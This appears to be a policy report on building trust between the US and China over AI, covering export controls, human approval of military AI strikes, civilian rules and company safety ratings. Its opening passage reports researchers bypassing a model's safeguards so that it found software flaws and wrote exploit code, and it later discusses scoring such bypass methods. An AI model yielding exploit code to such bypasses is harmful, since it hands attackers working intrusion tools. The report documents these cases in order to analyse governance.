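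Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that finding because it wanted its product back on sale. If the finding is correct, though, a foreign hacker denied access to Fable by the order could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

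Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a similar restriction without a public order. *Trump Pushes OpenAI to Stagger GPT-5.6 Release* (Curry, 2026) reported that the company limited the model to selected partners after requests from the government. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) put the number of partners at about 20, each approved by name. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July after further tests.

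The United States no longer has a standing entry for model weights on its control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one, but the government never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. BIS could presumably send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls this a "de-facto licensing regime". Foreign governments can't look up what would trigger the next letter, so this regime gives them little to rely on.

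### China's controls on rare earths and models

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

In April 2025, soon after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. On 9 October it added five more metals and extended the controls to goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This was China's version of the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing also planned to review each sale intended for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. After Trump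 and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirements.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 others, in fields from AI to solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies must register certain exports in advance until the ministries settle the final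 list.

The American order of June stopped foreigners from using an online service. The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology behind such services but leave websites, apps and programming interfaces alone, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. A hospital in Brazil could still use a Chinese chatbot through an app, but the developer would have to satisfy the Chinese authorities before the hospital could run the model on its own servers.

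Registration has so far been easy for the big developers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by 22 October, six days after the draft appeared. An account linked to Chinese state television said that companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Either the check is light or officials had started it earlier. Registration still matters for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

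### What the controls have done so far

The controls have made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Morales reported that ByteDance used B200s in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary. It would have had less reason to do so if it could have bought the chips for data centres in China. Rentals on that scale now need a licence too, according to Morrison Foerster. It is too early to tell how far this requirement will slow Chinese AI, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

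Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls have failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In their view, scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

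Neither point shows what would have happened without controls. Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad for much of this period, so the controls never cut off their access to these chips. OpenRouter's figures measure which models developers choose to use, and many choose based on price. The controls may have slowed Chinese companies at the frontier while also giving them a reason to become more efficient. The remote-access rule will be a better test of the controls' effect because it closes the largest legal workaround.

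After the United States allowed H200 sales to China, Chinese authorities discouraged companies there from buying the chips, even though they outperform domestic ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not putting the race to human-level AI ahead of every other goal. But the authorities could equally be expecting a long race and want chips that the United States can't cut off.

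The controls on Anthropic's models had a quicker effect on opinion abroad. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that no border could block it. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order. The developers almost certainly did not build their models in a few days, so the order probably affected their advertising and timing more than their plans. But foreign customers who had lost Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to take that advertising seriously.

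### Containment, retaliation, discrimination and surprise

The H200 rule, one of the American controls on chip sales to China, explicitly aims to keep China's advanced computing below America's, citing the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority." American officials reply that the rule let China buy more chips than before and that its checks focus on military users. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, also argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry, according to the bureau. But the limit on sales depends on how many chips Americans have bought, so better conduct by China would not raise it. This gives the Chinese government little reason to see the rule as anything but containment.

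**Controls also invite retaliation.** China issued its rare-earth rules of October 2025 ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both sides then suspended their new rules for a year in a truce. The escalation stopped because both governments had something to lose, which some defenders of controls see as proof that mutual dependence works. But each side also learned that it should reduce its dependence before the next dispute, and once both have done so, neither will have as much reason to step back.

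Export controls may also conflict with world trade rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat one another alike and forbids most limits on exports. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for "essential security interests" and says each country can decide for itself what those are. But in a 2019 case between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel ruled that panels can review some of these claims. The WTO stopped hearing appeals later that year, so a ruling against the United States would be hard to enforce.

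China is in a weak position to press the point because the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against its rare-earth export quotas in 2014. The norm still matters for trust, whether or not anyone enforces it. A rule that requires the same safeguards of every buyer is easier to defend than one that singles out particular countries. MacCarthy proposes such a rule for models, under which independent auditors would test all of them, American and Chinese, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

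Allies also complained in June that nobody had warned them about the order on Anthropic's latest models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which he dealt with as acting commerce secretary in 2013. President Obama assured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, and people in other countries concluded that it applied to them. After the Anthropic order, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries already putting public money into some 135 national AI projects.

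The argument that an emergency leaves no time for consultation would have been more convincing if the danger had been greater and the government had made its reasons public. A government could keep its emergency power and still publish the conditions for using it, call its allies first and set an expiry date. Anthropic and several other companies have started work on a scale that would help with the conditions. It would rate a method of bypassing safeguards by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the method that Amazon found would score low on new ability because weaker models could already do the same.

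### Allies with a common list

When allies control the same items, each can trade with the others without worrying that a partner will pass the goods to a rival. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, has worked on this principle since 1996. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and tell each other about some of the sales they make or refuse. Each member still makes its own licensing decisions. The members include Russia but not China.

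Wassenaar's lists change only by consensus, which became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some members then began to coordinate outside the group. In September 2024 the United States adopted controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, and dropped its licence requirement for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. The exemption rewards a partner for having a law it can show to others, and in principle any country that meets the standard can qualify.

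A shared control list can also be worded too broadly. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control "intrusion software", tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording would also cover ordinary work to find and repair flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. A list of dangerous AI abilities would have the same problem. The Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to find software flaws, something defenders also want models to do.

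Coordinated export controls mainly build trust among their members. For Beijing, a control list coordinated by ten countries is harder to evade than one country's list, and it looks more like containment.

### Access in return for safeguards

A supplier can also use a control to encourage good conduct by promising its technology to buyers who protect it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which President Biden's administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to do this for chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe how it divided the world into three groups:

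- **Close allies** could buy advanced chips with almost no restrictions.
- **Most other countries** could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each between 2025 and 2027. A country could double this by signing an agreement with the United States. Data centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security and reporting standards, though not for the very largest sites.
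- **Countries under an arms embargo**, including China and Russia, remained cut off.

The offer would give a country in the middle group more chips, and give Washington evidence that they were safe from theft and smuggling. But India and Israel, among others, objected to being in the group, and the rule gave countries no way to leave it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended adding one. The rule also let each company in these countries buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to cut this to around 300 at first, partly because a buyer could multiply its allowance by setting up shell companies.

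The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, that it would not enforce it. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips. A government that had begun to tighten its security in return for a higher cap would have borne the costs without getting the promised access. Such an exchange can build trust only if the supplier is also bound, for example by an agreement to keep supplying chips for five years unless inspectors find a breach.

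The Nuclear Suppliers Group has run a similar exchange for much longer. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries began meeting the next year and agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only if the buyer accepted international inspections. Since 1992 they have generally required a country without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws.

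The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not applied its rules evenly. In 2008 it exempted India, at American urging, although India does not allow inspections of its military facilities. Pakistan doesn't allow them either, but China has continued to build reactors there and argues that an older agreement covers the work. Each exception made it harder to persuade other buyers that the conditions were about safety.

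### Keeping dangerous models from third parties

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also the best precedent for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They agreed only that it would be bad for both if more countries got nuclear weapons, and neither asked the other to give up anything it already had. China joined in 2004.

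The US and Chinese governments could take the same approach to a short list of AI abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, or giving detailed advice on making a pathogen. Each government would require its own companies to test for these abilities and get approval before releasing a model's weights. If one government refused an export, it could tell the other, so that the customer couldn't simply buy from the other country. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell each other when they refuse to export dual-use goods.

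Such a control could be a better signal than a chip ban, because it restricts the government's own companies and applies to every foreign buyer. China's draft ban on exporting technology for malicious code is a step in this direction. However, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available to download when the draft came out, so the ban's value depends on whether the ministries ever stop a popular Chinese model.

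AI models are much harder to contain than reactor fuel, which is heavy, dangerous to handle and produced in few places. A single developer outside the agreement could undo the agreement by publishing a model with the same abilities. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 suggests how soon this can happen. A joint control would therefore only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, perhaps by some months. The delay could still be worthwhile if software companies used it to repair flaws that the restricted models had found.

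MacCarthy notes that American officials worry that China will use American models to attack infrastructure, and that Chinese leaders fear the same from the United States. An export ban does not address these fears, because a government that keeps malicious-code tools from foreigners could still give them to its own intelligence service. A government racing its rival in AI might welcome the ban for that reason. The rival would also want to know what limits apply to that government's own use of advanced models.

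## Rules on how AI may be used

A use rule is a national rule on what people may do with AI or how they must oversee its use. An army might require an officer's approval before a drone fires, and a parliament might ban employers from using AI to monitor workers' emotions.

Limits on military use matter most to a rival. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. If either lets its drones fire without an officer's approval, a software fault could start a fight that neither government wanted. If both require approval, each government has someone it can order to stop. Approval also takes time, during which a warning could arrive over the planned US-China incident channel.

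Rules on how AI may be used are harder to check than limits on hardware. An inspector who finds an undeclared chip has found a breach, but taking apart a drone doesn't show whether its software waits for an officer's approval before attacking. The camera, radio and processor are the same either way, and the owner can change the setting as soon as the inspector leaves. The Patriot air defence system, for example, can run with operators approving each shot or in an automatic mode, and the launcher looks the same in both. Reading the code would help only until the next update, and no armed force wants to show its code to a rival who could use it to fool the weapon.

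War also gives a government a reason to let weapons act without human approval. A drone that needs an operator's approval to strike becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. In Ukraine, both sides have fielded drones that steer themselves onto a target after losing contact with the pilot. A government that sincerely requires human control in peacetime may therefore drop the requirement in the first weeks of a war.

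### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first US-Chinese commitment of this kind. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A US-China AI 'turning point'?").

Even a leader racing to build the most powerful AI would hardly want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Each side can therefore expect the other to keep the promise, but the promise reveals little about how cautious either is. The following month, the US Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

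However, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president would still be in control but might have only minutes to find the mistake.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much wider commitment after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

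Bessent's two descriptions would have different effects. A rule covering any military decision would require a person to take part even when a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile, while a rule covering only major actions would let a swarm of drones carry out small strikes all day with no human involved. He did not define "major" or "involved", and an engineer who loaded a list of targets a month earlier was involved in some sense. It is also unclear whether an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid would count as a military action. The Lima statement covered far fewer decisions but used the stronger word "control".

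China's account of the meeting is more general and does not mention military use. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the leaders agreed. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said much the same about AI in general four weeks earlier.

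On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint text that was an obvious place to write the commitment down. The text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI or repeat the Lima sentence, though Russia may have been the reason for the omission.

A week later, a reporter asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary after the summit. The spokesperson, Chen Xi, replied that the two armed forces were in regular contact and that China was willing to help carry out the leaders' consensus. The reply did not mention AI. China's Ministry of National Defense published the exchange in *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) ("Transcript of the defence ministry's regular press conference, November 2026").

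None of this contradicts Bessent, since Xi's phrase is broad enough to include weapons. But American officials can't hold China to a sentence it has not published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

### What each country has already promised

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or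 require a person to approve each shot.

Taken literally, Bessent's words go further than the directive, which allows a weapon to choose its own targets if it has passed the reviews. American lawyers could argue, though, that the commander who launched it was "involved". If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to match Bessent's words, China would have better evidence of American policy than a television interview. A 2023 law would also require the Pentagon to report the change to Congress.

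The Pentagon has also sent signals in the other direction. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the armed forces an "AI-first" fighting force. CCTV News presented this to its Chinese audience as a headlong rush towards military AI.

China has published diplomatic positions but no equivalent of the American directive. In United Nations talks in 2018, it described the weapons that worried it as lethal, free from human intervention at every stage, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that may exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside this description, so China could support a ban on weapons that fit it and still build highly autonomous ones. Its 2021 position paper on military AI called more broadly for weapons to remain under human control. At a security forum in Beijing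 in September 2026, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for more dialogue as rivalry in AI and outer space grows, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

The wider declarations on military AI are all non-binding. Most came out of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | United States | China | Support |
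|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 countries |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse | Nearly 60 countries by late 2024 |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 countries |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of the 85 countries present |

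The United States and China endorsed the same text from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) only in 2023, when it called for little more than further discussion. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was more useful as a confidence-building measure because it listed steps that a government can take at home, such as legal reviews, training for operators, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the REAIM text in A Coruña, so REAIM now mostly builds confidence among middle powers.

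### What a government could show

Published military doctrine is the easiest evidence for a government to provide about how it will use AI. Rivals can read what officers are supposed to do, and an officer who has trained under a written rule may object to an order that breaks it. But a government that plans to ignore the rule could publish the same document.

A legal review of a weapon is fairly hard to fake. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties, including China, to check whether using each new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments seldom publish the results. They could publish the procedure, the number of weapons reviewed and the number sent back for changes, without naming any weapon. For AI, they should also state which software changes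 trigger a new review, because a retrained model may behave differently from the version the lawyers approved.

Publishing testing procedures raises the difficulty that Horowitz and Scharre identified, because good testing practice also helps a rival build better weapons. A government could avoid part of this problem by publishing only its rules for testing human control, such as how often testers cut the radio link and what the weapon must do then.

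Foreign officers who observe an exercise can see whether a crew waits for approval, but not whether it will do so the next day. A narrower promise about behaviour would be easier to check. For instance, the two navies could agree that any armed drone near the other side's ships will have a human controller who answers the radio within a minute. Either navy could test this by calling.

The two navies already have a forum where they could discuss such a rule. They met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 under a long-standing maritime safety agreement and reviewed a year of compliance with their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China's Ministry of National Defense. They also agreed on topics for their 2027 working groups.

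### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a government says a human approves every strike its AI proposes. The AI proposes 400 targets a day, and ten officers on eight-hour shifts review 40 each, so they have 12 minutes per target. The army then buys a faster model that proposes 4,000 targets a day, but the number of officers stays the same. The government's statement is still true, but the officers now have 72 seconds per target, which is long enough to read the AI's summary and look at a picture but not to compare the target with a second source.

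Something like this may already have happened. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds checking a target from an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Its sources said the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the army's records.

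The proportion of strikes that officers approve also would not show whether they review the AI's proposals properly. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, an officer who rejects only the wrong ones approves 90%, the same proportion as an officer who rejects every tenth proposal without reading it.

Planted errors are a better test. Airports already use them in baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An army could add proposed targets that it knows to be wrong, such as a school or a position held by its own soldiers, and block the strike if an officer approved one.

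Suppose careful officers catch 80% of wrong proposals and officers who check only superficially catch 20%. In a test with 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 12, the careful officers would pass 99% of the time and the others about once in 10,000 tests. Of the 40 wrong proposals among the original 400 each day, the careful officers would let through eight and the others 32.

Other records can support the test:

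| Record | Approval is probably a formality if | Review is probably real if |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Every target gets the same few seconds | Doubtful targets take longer |
| Files opened | Officers open only the AI's summary | They open the original images and a second source |
| Rejections | Officers give no reasons, and rejected targets soon reappear | Officers give reasons, and engineers act on them |
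| Workload | Commanders set a daily quota of approvals | Commanders slow the AI when the queue grows |
| Mistaken strikes | Nobody looks at the approval afterwards | Investigators find out what the officer saw |

No army would hand these records to a rival during a war, and if one did, it might have forged them. In a peacetime exercise, foreign observers could choose the planted errors from a sealed set and watch the officers work. This would show that the officers can catch mistakes when they have enough time. The army could give some assurance about its later conduct by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each day, as a government might for a chip register. If it later claimed that a strike was an accident, it could open that day's log.

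### How well people catch machine errors

Experiments suggest that people often miss the errors of a machine that is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flying task in 1999. Some students had an automated aid that warned them of most events. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

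Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right reading about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

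More accurate AI could make human oversight worse, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An officer whose AI is wrong about one target in a hundred may miss a larger share of its mistakes than an officer whose AI is wrong about half of them. Planting errors could reduce this effect by giving officers more mistakes to find.

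These were students, radiologists and volunteers, and none of them was choosing targets. The closest evidence on a military task comes from an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, so armies should be wary of assuming that a short training course is enough.

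Military operators have both acted on false alarms from their systems and rejected them. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

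In a more recent near miss, American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying nuclear material, according to a CNN report relayed by CCTV News. An officer took a second look and found that an analyst had written the intelligence report with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and that the analyst had missed the error. The officer caught it by asking where the intelligence report came from. An approval screen that showed only the conclusion would not have prompted that question.

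A rival wants mandatory human approval partly because it delays a strike and gives a person the chance to call it off. Even a mediocre overseer can serve these purposes if the army gives the overseer enough time and the authority to refuse. Some people object to mandatory approval altogether, and their objection is serious if accuracy is the only purpose of approval. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If an AI identifies targets more accurately than an officer, the officer may reject good proposals and approve bad ones.

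### Civilian rules in Europe and China

Rules on civilian use are often easier to check from abroad, because foreigners can try the products. But most of these rules, including China's rules for chatbots, reveal little about what a government would do with its most powerful AI.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned eight practices. They include:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
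- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public, except in certain searches, such as those for missing people. It does not cover military and national security uses, so foreign militaries cannot learn about European weapons from it. Its bans are more useful to foreign companies and to citizens who want to know how European employers and police may treat them.

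In China, AI services have had to label the text, images, audio and video they generate since September 2025. One label is visible to users, and another in the file's data identifies the service that made the file. In September 2026, Chinese authorities also published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the list of risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Unlike the labelling rules, the framework is not mandatory.

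Labels could help in a crisis. Suppose a video appears in which a Chinese general orders an attack on Taiwan. If the file still contains its hidden label, American analysts can see within minutes that a commercial service generated it. They can also generate a few videos in ordinary times to check whether Chinese apps add the labels. The method fails against anyone who strips out the label or uses a model that doesn't add one, as an intelligence service would. A missing label should therefore never count as evidence that a video is real.

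### How a shared standard makes results comparable

The EU and China will not agree on what chatbots may say. Under a Chinese technical document from 2024, companies must test their models with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Some of the questions check for political content that European law protects. A European regulator can therefore learn little from a model's passing the Chinese test about whether it is safe by European standards.

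The two regulators could still share a method for testing dangers that worry both, such as help with writing malicious code. A technical standard would specify how many requests to make, how testers choose them, how hard they try to get round the safeguards and who grades the answers. If a model gave dangerous help in three of 1,000 requests, or 0.3%, a regulator that allows up to 1% would approve it, while one that allows only 0.1% would refuse. Both would understand the result, and neither would have to repeat the test.

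Without a shared testing method, one laboratory might try simple requests on a model and report 0.3%, while another might spend days attacking the same model and report 8%. Their regulators could then suspect each other of hiding something.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. China has adopted the text as a national standard, so Chinese and American companies can work from the same requirements. However, the standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified company could still build something dangerous. European standards bodies drafted a separate standard for the AI Act, partly because the Act is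 meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set many of its own objectives.

China and the United States both take part in the committee that writes these standards. Xinhua reported that Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Standards for civilian products are a realistic place to start, because engineers can compare test methods without revealing anything about weapons.

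Human oversight would be a good subject for one of them. The AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system before anyone acts on it. If each person catches half of the wrong matches and they work independently, together they catch 75%:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

If two reviewers rely on the same misleading AI score, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer may add almost nothing. A shared standard could require testers to plant errors and report how many each pair of reviewers caught. European and Chinese border guards could take the same test under different laws. An army that later wanted to prove that its officers really review targets could then use a method its rival already understood.

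## Ratings and audits of AI companies

A company rating is a grade or score that an outside body publishes for an AI company's safety practices. Raters work mostly from public documents. Auditors also examine nonpublic records, which the company shares voluntarily or because a law requires it.

If the US government vouches for Anthropic, or the Chinese government for DeepSeek, the other government will assume that the endorsement is meant to defend a national champion. An outside body may be easier to believe, provided it knows enough about the company and does not depend on it.

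### How a rating is made

The rater first chooses its criteria, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. It gathers evidence from company documents, news reports and questionnaires, and reviewers score the company on each criterion. The rater then weights and combines the scores and publishes the result. Some raters show the company a draft before publication so that it can correct mistakes.

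If a rater scores two companies on how much they disclose and how well they control risks, the weight given to each score can change which company ranks first.

| | Disclosure | Risk control | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| **Company B** | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.35 |

Company A scores higher until risk control counts for 60% of the total, where the two companies tie at 2.3, and B scores higher beyond that. A foreign government that fears an accident should care more about risk control, B's strength, although it is harder to observe. Outsiders can count the documents a company has published, but they usually have to rely on its own account of what happens inside.

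### The newest scores

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and gave the six areas equal weight in a company's overall grade. Grades follow the American university scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

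| Company | Home country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American owner | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

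Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ the previous winter to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, and slightly more generous grading by one reviewer could have closed that gap.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses more narrowly on companies' published safety frameworks, which explain what dangers the companies will look for and what they will do if they find them. SaferAI says it aims to make frontier AI safer "through improved risk management practices" (quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*). It scores how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and assigns responsibility for them. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments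 in its policies. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI in one of the six areas it rates, though its own reviewers do the scoring. If both raters give a company's framework a low mark, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, covers only transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used for training. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then challenge their scores, and the resulting changes raised the average by almost ten points.

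The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored between 26 and 46. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models had cost about $10 million in total, so its disclosures are far less dangerous than a frontier company's would be. Its score is good evidence of openness but little evidence of how it would handle a model that could break into computer networks.

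### American and Chinese companies on one scale

In the AI Safety Index, the five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Some of this gap comes from what the companies disclose. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and none of the three has published a full safety framework.

The institute has tried to treat Chinese companies fairly. It gives reviewers a guide to Chinese AI law, and one of the seven reviewers is Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that China's rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies on some indicators. But the 2026 reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, calling this "complete passivity".

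China's generative AI rules leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the law does not make up for the lack of a published company framework covering the most dangerous internal work. A Chinese official could reply that the index rewards the American habit of companies writing their own rules, and that a company following a detailed national law has less need for its own framework. This would be a good answer if Chinese law covered the dangers in question.

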